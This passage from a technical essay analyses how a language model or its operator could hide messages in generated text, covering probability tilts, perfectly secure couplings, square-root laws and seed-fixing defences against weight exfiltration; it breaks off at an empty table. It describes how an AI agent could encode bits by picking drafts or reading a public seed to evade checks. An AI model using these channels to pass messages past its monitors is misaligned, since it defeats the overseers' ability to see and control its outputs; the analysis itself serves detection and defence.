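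The predictor gives the first name in the selected sequence a probability of 75%. If the text continues with that name, it gives the second 83%, and if the text keeps matching, it gives the third 90% and the fourth 94%. Once the text departs from the sequence, the predictor returns to 50/50. By the chain rule, the excess log loss is the sum of what each tilt away from 50/50 adds, averaged over real text. Real text matches the first ten names only about once in a thousand times, so the last ten choices add just 0.007 nats, even though their tilts are the strongest. But when the predictor generates the text itself, the complete sequence appears half the time.

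The ceiling on D(q||p) still holds, because that divergence averages over generated text. The divergence is 6.24 nats in this example, or exactly 9.0 bits. So a low loss on existing text is weak evidence of how the predictor behaves in contexts that arise mainly when it writes its own continuation. An evaluator could catch such tilts by comparing the reported probabilities with p on generated text, though this again requires a good estimate of p.

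### Weak tilts need long codes

A predictor that keeps every tilt small stays near 1.443 bits per nat, but it needs many choices to send each bit. If it tilts an even choice by five points, to 55/45 or 45/55 depending on the message, each choice carries 0.0072 bits, so one bit takes about 140 choices. If one word in ten is an even choice, that is about 1,400 words of text. A bit takes about 3,500 choices with a one-point tilt and between five and six with a 25-point tilt.

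These are averages for long messages with efficient codes. A reader who wants a single bit has to rely on a majority vote. If the predictor tilts 139 choices by five percentage points toward A for "yes" or toward B for "no", the majority is right only 88% of the time. Reaching 99% takes about 540 choices and an excess loss of 2.7 nats, almost four times the theoretical minimum for a bit.

Longer messages yield more bits per nat because a code can spread each part of the message over many choices. Polyanskiy and Wu give an approximation for the number of bits a code can carry at a given error rate. By this approximation, with five-point tilts and one failure in a thousand, a 100-bit message needs about 22,000 choices and a 1,000-bit message needs about 162,000, or 220 and 162 choices per bit. The total excess loss is about 110 nats for the shorter message and 814 for the longer one, so the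 reader recovers 0.91 and 1.23 bits per nat.

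## How can a message in the random draw cost no loss at all?

Tilting the reported probabilities always increases the expected log loss. A controlled draw leaves them unchanged and selects the output using numbers that carry the message, so the excess log loss is zero however long the message is. The ratio of message bits to nats of excess loss therefore has no finite value, and the entropy of p limits the message instead.

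### Cachin's model

Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, start from Simmons's story of two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who may write to each other while a warden reads every letter. If the warden finds a hidden message, he stops the correspondence and punishes them. Encryption alone doesn't help, because the warden would notice an encrypted letter.

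*An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) treats detecting a hidden message as a statistical test. A sender turns a message into a text, and a reader recovers the message with a secret key the two share. A watcher sees the text and knows the method and the distribution of ordinary texts, but doesn't have the key, and must decide whether the text is ordinary or carries a message.

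Cachin measures security by D(p||s), where p is the distribution of ordinary texts and s is the distribution of the sender's texts, averaged over messages and keys. If D(p||s) is zero, the two distributions are identical and the method is perfectly secure.

Excess log loss compares p with q, the probabilities the predictor reports. Cachin's divergence uses the same formula but replaces q with s, the distribution of the texts that actually come out. The two are equal under a constant tilt and an independent random draw, but they can differ when the draw is controlled.

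A small divergence D limits every test the watcher could run, because sorting texts into "alarm" and "no alarm" cannot increase the divergence. A watcher who never raises a false alarm must miss a hidden message with probability at least e^(−D), which is 99% when D is 0.01 nats. When D is zero, any test raises the alarm equally often for texts with and without a hidden message, however much computing power the watcher has.

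The divergence has to be measured over the whole text. Cachin proposed a looser definition for long sequences, which requires only that the divergence per symbol tend to zero. Wang and Moulin object that the total divergence can still grow without limit, in which case the watcher's error rate tends to zero and the name "perfect security" is misleading.

### An even choice carries a whole bit

In the even choice between suppliers A and B, any random number below 0.5 gives A. When the number is written in binary, its first digit after the point is 0 for A and 1 for B. In a controlled draw, that digit is an encrypted bit of the message.

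The sender can encrypt a message bit by flipping it if the key bit is 1 and leaving it unchanged if the key bit is 0. The reader uses the same key bit to undo this and recover the message bit. If each key bit is a fair coin toss and the sender uses it only once, the encrypted bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, even if the message is "yes" nine times in ten. *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) gives this operation as its example of how to make any message look uniformly random.

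Without the key, the text and the message are independent, so their mutual information is zero and the watcher learns nothing about the message. The reader has the key and learns one bit from the text. The predictor still assigns each of the two continuations a probability of 1/2, so its expected loss does not change.

The same is true of longer texts. Independent fair bits have the same distribution whether they come from a random number generator or a cipher, so a sampler that uses them will produce every text with its ordinary probability, even when later choices depend on earlier ones. The message has to be encrypted because if the sender used one unencrypted bit for twenty choices in a row, each choice would look fair on its own, but the watcher would see twenty As or twenty Bs.

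Real ciphers usually stretch a short key into a long run of bits that only look random. The guarantee then holds only against watchers who lack the computing power to tell these bits from truly random ones.

This doesn't contradict the ceiling of 1.443 bits per nat of D(q||p), which assumed the random numbers were independent of the message. Once we fix the encrypted bit, the output is certain, and its divergence from 50/50 is 0.693 nats, or exactly one bit. This divergence no longer appears in the reported probabilities, which are all that log loss scores.

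If encrypted bits set the direction of each tilt in the earlier code that switches between 70/30 and 30/70, the outputs again have exactly the honest distribution, and a watcher who has only the text cannot detect the message. But the predictor has to report the tilted probabilities, which an auditor could see, and the tilts add 0.087 nats of excess loss per choice while carrying only 0.119 bits.

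### The entropy limit

The output's entropy limits how many bits the reader can learn, because the mutual information between the message and the output can't exceed it. Under perfect security the output has distribution p, so the limit is H(p). *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses output entropy to bound how fast someone could smuggle a model's parameters out through its answers.

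A 60/40 choice has an entropy of 0.97 bits, a 90/10 choice 0.47 and a 99.9/0.1 choice about 0.01. For a given number of continuations, entropy is highest when they are equally likely, so a controlled draw can hide the most information in near-equal choices.

The entropies of successive choices add up, with each one averaged over the texts that could precede it. If a text of 10,000 words contains 1,000 choices between two equally likely words, and the context determines every other word, a controlled draw can carry 1,000 bits with no excess loss. Sending the same 1,000 bits through weak tilts would add at least 693 nats of loss.

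### Perfect security and couplings

Many choices don't split evenly. If the odds without a hidden message are 60/40 and a single fair bit selects the supplier, the output will be 50/50, which someone who watches long enough can detect. To reproduce 60/40 exactly, the sender has to add randomness of its own.

The sender can do this with a coupling, which is a joint distribution with two given marginals. Here the marginals are the distribution of the encrypted message and the distribution p of the output. We can write the coupling as a table with a row for each message and a column for each continuation. Each row must add up to the probability of its message, and each column to the probability of its continuation under p. The sender finds the row for the message and picks a continuation with probabilities proportional to the entries in that row.

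Schroeder de Witt and colleagues prove that an encoding is perfectly secure exactly when it comes from a coupling. Any encoding defines a table in which each entry is the probability of a message times the probability that the encoding turns that message into a given continuation. Each row adds up to the probability of its message, as a coupling requires. The column totals are the distribution of the output. Perfect security means that this distribution is p, which is also the only other condition for the table to be a coupling.

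Some couplings are useless for communication. If the sender ignores the message and draws from p, every row has the same proportions, the output is perfectly secure and the reader learns nothing. To compare couplings, write X for the encrypted message and S for the output. Then

I(X;S) = H(X) + H(S) − H(X,S)

The marginals fix H(X) and H(S), so the sender can change only the joint entropy H(X,S). Schroeder de Witt and colleagues conclude that a perfectly secure encoding carries the most information exactly when it uses a minimum-entropy coupling, meaning a coupling with the lowest possible joint entropy.

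Suppose there are three suppliers with honest probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the sender has a two-bit message. After encryption, each of the message's four possible values has a probability of 1/4.

| Encrypted message | Supplier A | Supplier B | Supplier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Total | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The message has an entropy of 2 bits, the output 1.5 bits, and the two together 2 bits, so the reader gets 2 + 1.5 − 2 = 1.5 bits. If the output is B or C, the reader learns both bits of the message. If it is A, the reader learns only that the first bit is 0. The average is 1.5 bits, which equals the entropy of p, so all of the output's entropy carries information about the message.

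The 60/40 choice with a one-bit message is less tidy.

| Encrypted message | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A message of 0 always gives A, while a message of 1 gives B four times in five and A otherwise. A reader who sees B knows that the bit is 1, but a reader who sees A has only a five-in-six chance of being right that it is 0. The joint entropy of the message and the choice is 1.36 bits, so the reader gets 1 + 0.97 − 1.36 = 0.61 bits out of a possible 0.97. The missing 0.36 bits are the randomness that the sender had to add to keep the probabilities of A and B at 0.6 and 0.4.

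Longer messages waste less of the randomness in the draw. With two continuations, the best coupling splits at most one message value between them, and every other value fully determines the output. A split value comes up half the time when there are two possible values, but less than once in a thousand times when there are 1,024.

| Length of message (bits) | Information from one 60/40 choice (bits) |
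|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.97 |

One choice still reveals less than one bit of a ten-bit message, so the sender needs more choices to send the rest. But the sender can get very close to the entropy limit without giving up perfect security.

A sender who accepts less than perfect security can also treat a near-equal choice as even. If the honest odds are 51/49 and encrypted bits select the output directly, each choice carries a full bit and the excess log loss is still zero. The output is then 50/50, which diverges from the honest odds by about 0.0002 nats, so the sender gets about 5,000 bits per nat of Cachin's divergence. Treating a 60/40 choice as even gives only about 50 bits per nat. By the rule of thumb for detectors, a watcher would need roughly 35,000 of the 51/49 choices to notice the discrepancy, by which time the reader would have received one bit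 from each.

### Finding the best coupling

Finding a minimum-entropy coupling is hard when there are many continuations. Joint entropy is lowest when the probabilities in one distribution can be grouped to form those in the other. For example, four probabilities of 1/4 can be grouped into 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Checking whether such a grouping exists is a packing problem, and the number of possible arrangements grows very quickly with the number of continuations. Compton (2025), in *Efficient ε-approximate minimum-entropy couplings*, notes that finding the minimum-entropy coupling is strongly NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P equals NP.

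Good approximations are much easier to find. A greedy algorithm takes the largest remaining probability in each distribution, assigns the smaller of the two to that pair of outcomes, subtracts it from both, and repeats until nothing remains. For the 60/40 choice and a one-bit message, it finds the best table. *Minimum-Entropy Coupling Approximation Guarantees Beyond the Majorization Barrier* (Compton, Katz and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for two distributions, the joint entropy of the greedy table is always within about 0.53 bits of the minimum. The best earlier guarantee was one bit. The paper also gives exact algorithms, which take exponential time.

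Compton's 2025 paper removes the fixed gap in theory. For two distributions and any error ε, its algorithm gets within ε bits of the minimum in time polynomial in the number of continuations. But the polynomial's exponent grows faster than 1/ε² as ε shrinks. Compton considers the algorithm too slow for most uses and expects the exact exponential-time methods to be faster in some settings, so the greedy algorithm remains the practical choice.

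These errors affect only how much the message can carry. Finding the best coupling is NP-hard, but that doesn't help a watcher, because every table the algorithms produce has the right row and column totals. A poor approximation is therefore just as secure as the best coupling.

A language model can produce far too many texts to list, so practical methods couple the message with one token at a time and update the reader's probabilities for the message after each token. Sokota, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions*, prove that a family of these methods always yields a valid coupling of the message with the whole text. They observe low joint entropy in experiments but don't guarantee it. Their new version also removes the earlier requirement that the message either consist of independent parts or have few possible values.

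### The original experiments

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested a token-by-token method on the 2019 language model GPT-2, the speech model WaveRNN and the image model Image Transformer. They sent random 80-bit messages and compared the method with arithmetic coding, Meteor and adaptive dynamic grouping. Those three methods come close to the ordinary output distribution but generally don't match it exactly.

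With the coupling method, the measured divergence per token was no larger than the computer's rounding error. With arithmetic coding and adaptive dynamic grouping, it was many orders of magnitude larger. Meteor did better than those two on uniform noise but also diverged on the realistic outputs. The experiment measured the divergence as D(s||p), whereas Cachin's definition uses D(p||s), but both are zero under perfect security.

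Exact security did not reduce capacity in these tests. The coupling method handled the message in blocks, and with 20-bit blocks it used a larger share of the available entropy than any other method on all three models. If anything, the comparison favored arithmetic coding and Meteor, because the researchers discarded the roughly 3% of runs in which those methods got stuck. The coupling method's drawback was speed, since with 20-bit blocks the coupling took about ten times as long as running the model, and with 10-bit blocks about a tenth as long. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) still describes the method as too slow for a full vocabulary and reports that it makes occasional bit errors.

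The entropy limit is also a useful check on reported capacities. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues write that 30 seconds of synthetic voicemail from WaveRNN could hide 225 kilobytes. But at 24,000 steps a second and an average entropy of 0.35 bits per step, the recording has only about 252,000 bits of entropy, or 31.5 kilobytes, so the figure was probably meant to be in kilobits.

Security in these experiments means that a watcher can't tell text carrying a hidden message from the model's ordinary output. In one test, that ordinary output came from GPT-2 restricted to its 40 most likely tokens at each step. The text carrying the message did not have to resemble human writing, so a watcher could still conclude that a machine wrote it.

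### What the sender needs

The sender and the reader need a shared key. Without one, anyone who knows the method could decode the texts and check whether a meaningful message came out. In Wang and Moulin's method, undetectability also depends on the key, which selects a random rearrangement that makes the altered text match the ordinary distribution. They study a harder problem, where the sender can make only limited changes to an existing text of independent symbols. Even there, hidden messages can grow in proportion to the text's length. If the symbols are equally likely and the measure of change treats them symmetrically, perfect security doesn't reduce the capacity.

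Both parties also need to know p, because they have to compute the same coupling. This is easy for text from a language model, because the sampling software already has the probabilities and a reader with the same model and prompt can recompute them, apart from small rounding differences. Both use the model's reported q, and any difference between q and the honest distribution adds excess loss whether or not there is a message. For human writing, nobody knows p exactly, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues list this among the main limitations of their approach.

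A sender doesn't always need to know p. If successive choices are independent and have the same probabilities, "A then B" is exactly as likely as "B then A", whatever those probabilities are, so the order can carry a bit. At 60/40, the two names in a pair differ 48% of the time, which gives 0.24 bits per choice instead of 0.97. A sender can also search through ordinary texts for one whose hash (a short code computed from the text) equals the message, a method Wang and Moulin credit to Cachin. If all hashes are equally common, a ten-bit message requires searching about a thousand texts on average, and a twenty-bit message about a million.

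*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) proves that for some distributions over texts of n symbols, any perfectly secure system with a fixed positive rate needs a program whose length grows exponentially with n. *Using Kolmogorov Complexity for Understanding Some Limitations on Steganography* (Ryabko and Ryabko, 2009) traces this to sets of texts so irregular that no description is much shorter than a full list. Text from a language model isn't that irregular, because the model is itself a fairly short program for computing p.

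The sender must also control the random numbers, which the sampling software derives from a starting value called a seed. A predictor that only reports probabilities does not control the draw. If it reports p and the random numbers are independent of the message, the mutual information between the message and the output is zero. The capacity is therefore available to whoever runs the sampler. In the scenario that Rinberg and colleagues study, this is an attacker who has taken over the server. An AI agent that writes several drafts and releases one has some of the same control, because it can look for a draft whose hash fits the message.

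Publicly fixing the seed removes the channel. The model, the prompt and the seed together determine the text, so the text has no entropy left once all three are known. Anyone who has them can run the model again and detect a change to even one token. Cachin's watcher cannot make this check because it sees only the text. Someone other than the sender must fix the seed in advance, because the sender could otherwise try seeds until one gave the desired text.

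Rounding differences between computers can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied, so a verifier has to tolerate some mismatches. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, conclude that such checks can limit the channel but not remove it. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, Rinberg and colleagues reduced the information an attacker could extract to less than 0.5% of the original amount.

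The text must also reach the reader unchanged. Cachin's watcher only observes, but a watcher who rewords every text may destroy the message without finding out whether there was one.

### Does a hidden message make a text more complex?

A recent theorem seems at first to rule out perfect security. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text, written K, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million repetitions of one letter have a very low complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits. Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, considers a program that rewrites a text T₁ as a new text T₂ with the same meaning and a hidden payload P. The theorem states that

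K(T₂) ≥ K(T₁) + K(P) − O(log n)

where n is the combined length of the two texts. Apart from a small logarithmic term, the rewritten text must be more complex than the original by at least the complexity of the payload. The idea is that if fixed programs can recover both T₁ and P from T₂, then T₂ must contain all the information in both. Since the payload has nothing to do with the original text, the two amounts add up.

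Shportko accepts that systems with zero divergence exist. This is compatible with the theorem, which is about one text and its rewritten version, whereas perfect security is about two distributions. In a text with 1,000 even choices between supplier names, the sequence of names almost certainly has a complexity of about 1,000 bits if an honest sampler makes the choices, and about the same if 1,000 encrypted bits determine them. The payload replaces randomness that would have been there anyway, and there is no original text to preserve alongside it.

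The proof also needs a stronger assumption than it states. Shportko counts two texts as having the same meaning if a short program can produce each of them from some common description. Any two texts meet this condition, because the description could be the two texts placed side by side. The proof then assumes that the description can be recovered from T₂ alone, which doesn't follow. The bound holds if T₁ can be recovered from T₂. But a rewrite that replaces the original's arbitrary word choices with payload bits loses those choices, so its complexity need not rise.

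Shportko tested the prediction with a method that hides three bits in each sentence. A language model rewrites the sentence to suggest one of eight colours, so "months of effort" became "months of bloodshed and effort" to suggest red. Because Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed, the experiment used the Binoculars score, which measures how poorly language models predict a text. Across 300 samples, the average score was 1.65 for the texts with hidden colours and 1.34 after another rewrite meant to remove them. The difference is statistically clear, but the comparison leaves out the original sentences, so it doesn't directly test whether hiding a message raised the score. The method also puts unusual words into the text, which a controlled draw never has to do. Under perfect security, any score computed from the text alone, including Binoculars, would have the same distribution with or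 without a message.

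## When does the hidden message grow with the text, and when only with its square root?

A predictor that only reports probabilities doesn't control the random draw, so it has to signal by tilting those probabilities. A watcher without the key sees only the average effect of the tilts. If the tilts average out to the honest distribution, the hidden message can grow in proportion to the length of the text while the text remains statistically ordinary. If they can't average out and the total divergence from the honest distribution has a fixed limit, the message can grow only with the square root of the length.

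Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, proved both results for covert communication. A transmitter and a reader share a secret key, and an adversary who receives the same signal as the reader tries to tell whether the transmitter is sending a message or is off. The divergence D(s||p) over the whole transmission must stay below a limit δ. Here s is the distribution of the signal when the transmitter is sending, and p is its distribution when the transmitter is off. For a predictor, "off" means reporting the honest distribution, and each tilt it can make is another signal. Cachin's measure reverses the arguments of the divergence, but the two measures are nearly equal at the small divergences considered here.

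### Tilts that average out

The hidden message can grow in proportion to the text's length only if p is a weighted average of the available tilted distributions. This mixture condition lets the predictor reduce the bias term of the golden formula, D(q̄||p), to zero, and a watcher without the key can detect only that term.

To prove that this works over a long text, Wang and colleagues use a random codebook. The key assigns each message a sequence of tilts, picked independently with the weights that make the average equal p. To a watcher who doesn't know the codebook, every output has distribution p, so the divergence is zero at any length. The reader knows the codebook and looks for the sequence of tilts that best fits the text. By Shannon's coding theorem, this almost always succeeds in a long text if the message is shorter than the mutual information per choice times the number of choices,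 n. If the tilts instead average to some q̄ other than p, the total divergence is at least n × D(q̄||p), which eventually exceeds any fixed limit.

Suppose a text contains 10,000 even choices between suppliers A and B, and the predictor can report 75/25 or 25/75. Used equally often, these average to 50/50. As calculated earlier, each such tilt carries 0.189 bits and adds 0.144 nats of excess log loss, so for the whole text:

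Information = 10,000 × 0.189 ≈ 1,890 bits

Excess log loss = 10,000 × 0.144 ≈ 1,440 nats

The watcher sees no divergence, but a scorer with access to the reported probabilities sees a 25-point error at every choice. Wang and colleagues include the same channel as a radio example, where the need to stay hidden doesn't reduce the capacity. They also prove that the best code never uses the "off" signal. An honest report would give the reader less information without making the text look any more ordinary.

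ZivariFard, Wang and Ashikhmin (2026) prove in *From Classical to Quantum Channels* that, with two continuations, the condition holds exactly when the honest probability lies between the lowest and highest probabilities that the other signals can produce. The condition is harder to satisfy with more continuations. Suppose each tilt on the shortlist of ten raises one supplier's probability and lowers the other nine equally. The condition then holds only if the predictor can raise all ten, because a supplier it can never raise will appear too rarely however it mixes the other tilts.

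ZivariFard and colleagues also show that, with two outputs and at least three signals, a sender who can choose which signal counts as "off" can always meet the condition. This matters if a watcher doesn't know p and compares the text with the predictor's own past output. Suppose the predictor can report 50/50, 60/40 or 70/30, but can never favor B. If it normally reports 50/50, it can't offset the extra As that come from reporting 60/40 or 70/30. If it normally reports 60/40, it can switch between 50/50 and 70/30 without changing how often A appears, and send about 300 bits in 10,000 choices.

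### Tilts that all lean one way

If the predictor can report only 50/50 or 75/25, every signal adds to the number of As. It can stay hidden only by tilting rarely. Let μ be the share of choices at which it reports the tilted distribution q. When μ is small,

Information ≈ nμ D(q||p)

Divergence seen by the watcher ≈ ½nμ² Σ (q(x) − p(x))²/p(x)

The information is proportional to μ and the divergence to μ². To keep the divergence at δ, the predictor has to shrink μ in proportion to √(δ/n), and the total information then grows as

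L√(nδ), where L = D(q||p) / √(½ Σ (q(x) − p(x))²/p(x))

If several tilts are available, the predictor uses the mixture that gives the largest L.

Wang and colleagues prove that no code can do better in the limit of long texts. Fano's inequality limits a reliable message to little more than the mutual information between the signals and the text. This mutual information is at most n times the information per choice for the average mix of signals, and the total divergence is at least n times the divergence of the average output. Both bounds depend only on the average mix, which reduces the problem to the calculation above. To show that a code can reach this rate, they again use a random codebook. The standard coding theorem doesn't apply because the information per choice tends to zero, so they use Chebyshev's inequality to show that the information the reader obtains stays close enough to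 its average.

For the 75/25 tilt, with 10,000 choices and a total divergence of 0.1 nats:

D(q||p) = 0.75 ln 1.5 + 0.25 ln 0.5 = 0.131 nats

√(½ × (0.0625/0.5 + 0.0625/0.5)) = 0.354

L = 0.131/0.354 = 0.370

L√(nδ) = 0.370 × √1,000 = 11.7 nats ≈ 17 bits

The predictor tilts only about 89 of the 10,000 choices, which adds 22 As to a count with a standard deviation of 50. By Pinsker's inequality, the false-alarm and miss rates of any test add up to at least 0.78. With 40,000 choices, the predictor can tilt 179 of them and send about 34 bits, so four times the text only doubles the message. With tilts in both directions, four times the text would quadruple the message to about 7,500 bits.

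Even 17 bits is optimistic for a text of this length, because it is an average and the actual amount of information varies a great deal with only 89 tilted choices. A normal approximation suggests that a reader who must be right nine times in ten could receive only about half as many bits. The variation matters less in longer texts. With a million choices, the limit is about 169 bits, and the same reader could receive roughly 140.

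The predictor sends more bits under the same limit on divergence when it uses stronger tilts, because it can concentrate its signal in fewer choices. But stronger tilts also add more log loss.

| One-way tilt | Choices tilted out of 10,000 | Information (bits) | Excess log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55/45 | 447 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 75/25 | 89 | 17 | 13 |
| 99/1 | 46 | 42 | 74 |

All three rows have a divergence of 0.1 nats. The strongest tilt is best for avoiding detection by a watcher, while the weakest keeps log loss per bit lowest.

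### A sender who doesn't know p exactly

Steganography also has a square-root law, which applies when the sender controls the choice but has an imperfect estimate of p. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, recounts that experiments in 2004 suggested slower-than-linear growth and that a square-root law was first proved in 2006. Ross Anderson had suspected in 1996 that the safe rate might fall to zero, because a longer text gives the watcher a better estimate of its statistics.

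In a doctoral dissertation on hiding messages in digital images, Filler gives a short proof for independent two-way choices. Suppose a human writer picks supplier A with probability p, and a sender replaces a share β of the writer's choices with message bits that give A with probability q. The key tells the reader which choices to look at. The total divergence is approximately

nβ²(p − q)²/(2p(1 − p))

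To keep this below a fixed limit, the sender must reduce β in proportion to 1/√n, so the number of replaced choices, nβ, can grow only with √n. If β shrinks more slowly, the watcher can count the As and raise an alarm when the total passes the midpoint between its two expected values. By Chebyshev's inequality, both error rates of this test tend to zero.

If the sender treats every choice as even and replaces it with an encrypted bit, q is 50%. With the divergence again limited to 0.1 nats, the capacity depends on how far the writer's true odds are from even.

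| Error in the sender's estimate | Choices the sender can replace before reaching the limit | Bits in 10,000 choices | Bits in 40,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 50,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 1 percentage point | 500 | 2,200 | 4,500 |
| 5 percentage points | 20 | 440 | 890 |

A short text can therefore carry a full bit per choice even if the estimate is slightly wrong. The square-root law applies once the accumulated error reaches the limit, and reducing the error tenfold lets the text grow a hundred times longer before that happens.

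The sender can hide slightly more information by using the positions of the changes to carry it. With a Hamming code, the sender can hide ten bits in 1,023 choices by changing at most one of them. Filler shows that such coding raises the growth of the hidden message from √n to √n log n. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) explains that covert radio lacks the logarithmic factor because its reader receives a noisy signal. The same applies to a tilting predictor, because the random draw adds noise to every signal.

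Ker reports that the key must also grow at least in proportion to the payload for the square-root law to hold. With a shorter key, there are few enough possible sets of positions that a watcher can search them.

Filler, Ker and Jessica Fridrich extended the law to Markov sources, in which each choice depends on the one before. Ker conjectures that it also holds for more general sources, as long as the influence of past choices decays exponentially. Ordinary prose may not meet this condition, because a name on the first page can determine a word on the last. For JPEG images, an experiment that Filler reproduces measured the largest payload that left a detector's error rate unchanged. That payload grew as image size to the power 0.53 or 0.54, close to the predicted 0.5.

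### How errors in p accumulate

Errors in opposite directions don't cancel, because the divergence adds up their squares. Suppose a predictor overestimates A by one percentage point in half of 10,000 50/50 choices and underestimates it by one point in the rest. The total number of As will look normal, but a watcher who knows p at each choice can add up the log ratios and find about two nats of evidence on average, the same as if every error had favoured A.

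Errors about how choices depend on each other can be worse. Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich's *Provably Secure Steganography with Imperfect Sampling* warns that insufficient knowledge of past states can have catastrophic results. Suppose a human writer mentions two names, A and B, equally often overall but repeats the previous name 90% of the time. A sender who picks each name independently with equal probability will repeat the previous one only 50% of the time. Each choice then gives the watcher 0.51 nats of evidence on average, so by the rule of thumb for detectors, about 14 choices are enough to detect the sender with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand.

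A sender also needs an upper limit on the error in its estimate of p. Without one, it can't tell from Filler's formula what share of the choices it can safely replace. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) describes a similar problem in radio. A transmitter can send a message that grows with √n if it knows a minimum for the noise at the watcher's receiver. Without that minimum, the message in the paper's construction has to grow more slowly than √n.

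If the watcher compares the text with a language model's ordinary output, the model's errors about human writing don't matter. A sender with access to the model knows q exactly, so a controlled draw can carry a message whose length grows in proportion to the text's. The steganographic square-root law applies to a sender who wants to pass as human, or who has only an approximate copy of the model.

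### Exceptions to the square-root law

The reordering method described earlier works without knowing p. For independent 60/40 choices, it carries only 0.24 bits per choice when it swaps pairs, but up to 0.70 with blocks of ten and up to 0.93 with blocks of a hundred. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* shows that the rate approaches the entropy, here 0.97 bits, as the blocks get longer, so the message can grow in proportion to the text. But the method requires the different orders to be exactly equally likely. In real text, the odds change with the context, so swapping two names usually changes the text's probability at least slightly.

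The hidden message can also grow faster than the square root if the sender can tell which choices are safest. *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) describes experiments in which a sender spread a message over up to 16,000 images, favouring those in which a detector responded least to hidden data. When the sender and the watcher used the same detector, the safe payload grew roughly as the number of images to the power 0.85. Dworetzky and Fridrich attribute this to the many images in which hidden data hardly affects the detector. When the sender and the watcher used different detectors, the exponent generally fell, regardless of whose detector was better.

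The same reasoning applies to text. Suppose a sender knows the size of its error at each choice but not the direction, and the errors are spread evenly from zero upward. If it uses the choices with the smallest errors first, its message can grow as n to the power 2/3. Among near-equal choices, this sender gains most from those whose odds it knows most precisely.

The message can also grow in proportion to the text when the watcher is unsure of the honest odds. Suppose the predictor can tilt only toward A, and the watcher knows the honest odds only to within one percentage point. The predictor can then report 75/25 at 4% of choices, which raises the share of As from 50% to 51%, and the watcher can't tell this from honest odds of 51%. The message is about 73 bits in 10,000 choices and about 290 in 40,000, compared with 17 and 34 when the watcher knows the odds exactly. ZivariFard and colleagues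 list several similar results, in which a watcher's uncertainty about the channel restores linear growth.

That advantage lasts only while the watcher is uncertain of the odds, and 2,500 ordinary choices are enough to estimate them to within about one percentage point. If the ordinary text available for comparison grows along with the suspicious text, the margin of error shrinks as 1/√n, and the message is again limited to roughly √n. Ker's *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (2010) finds a parallel to the square-root law for detectors with imperfect information.

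Extra information about the context can also help the watcher. In *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (2026), Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues consider a watcher who first subtracts everything predictable from a radio signal. The message still grows with √n, but its size is also proportional to the variance of what remains. In text, one name may seem as likely as another to someone who sees only the recommendation, while someone who has also read the order may be almost certain which name will appear.

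A predictor that knows the random numbers in advance has a much larger advantage. *Covert Communication with Channel-State Information at the Transmitter* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2017) shows that on some channels where hidden information otherwise grows only as √n, it can grow linearly if the transmitter knows part of the noise and the watcher doesn't. For a predictor, the noise is the random draw. Suppose the next random number is 0.6, which would give B at honest odds of 50/50. The predictor can get A instead by reporting just over 60% for A. If it can tilt the odds by up to 25 points either way, it can choose the name whenever the number lies between 0.25 and 0.75, which is half the time.

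If the predictor knows all the random numbers in advance and the key is long enough, Lee and colleagues' formula gives half a bit per choice, or 5,000 bits in 10,000 choices. The outputs still have exactly the honest distribution. The predictor has to tilt only about a quarter of its reports, and only far enough to change the result, so the excess log loss is about 113 nats, which works out to about 44 hidden bits per nat. The ceiling of 1.443 bits per nat doesn't apply because the reports depend on the random numbers.

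A public seed may not stop a controlled draw if the model can read the seed and compute the random numbers from it. Rerunning the model will then reproduce the same text and reveal nothing wrong. Whoever runs the system can avoid this by committing to a seed in advance and hiding it from the model until the text is complete.

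## What changes when only the top-ranked answer or a yes-or-no decision is released?

Shifting the probabilities by one percentage point changes only one choice in a hundred when the system draws its answer at random, but a slightly larger shift can change every choice when the system always releases the top-ranked answer.

### The cost of reversing a ranking

If the predictor's honest probabilities are 51% for supplier A and 49% for supplier B, it must shift slightly more than one percentage point from A to B to rank B first. This adds just over 0.0002 nats to its expected log loss. If it uses the ranking to send random bits, with A for 0 and B for 1, the honest ranking already matches the bit half the time. The average added loss is therefore about 0.0001 nats per bit, or about 10,000 bits per nat. The ceiling of 1.443 bits per nat doesn't apply here because it assumes that an independent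 random draw turns the report into the output.

If the gap between the two honest probabilities is g, a reversal adds about g²/2 nats when g is small. The predictor can then send about 4/g² random bits per nat, a rate that grows without limit as g approaches zero. Felicio proves in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) that changing the top-ranked token requires a total variation of at least g/2. By Pinsker's inequality, a reversal therefore adds at least g²/2 nats, however many other continuations there are.

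| Honest odds | Excess log loss per reversal (nats) | Random bits per nat |
|---|---|---|
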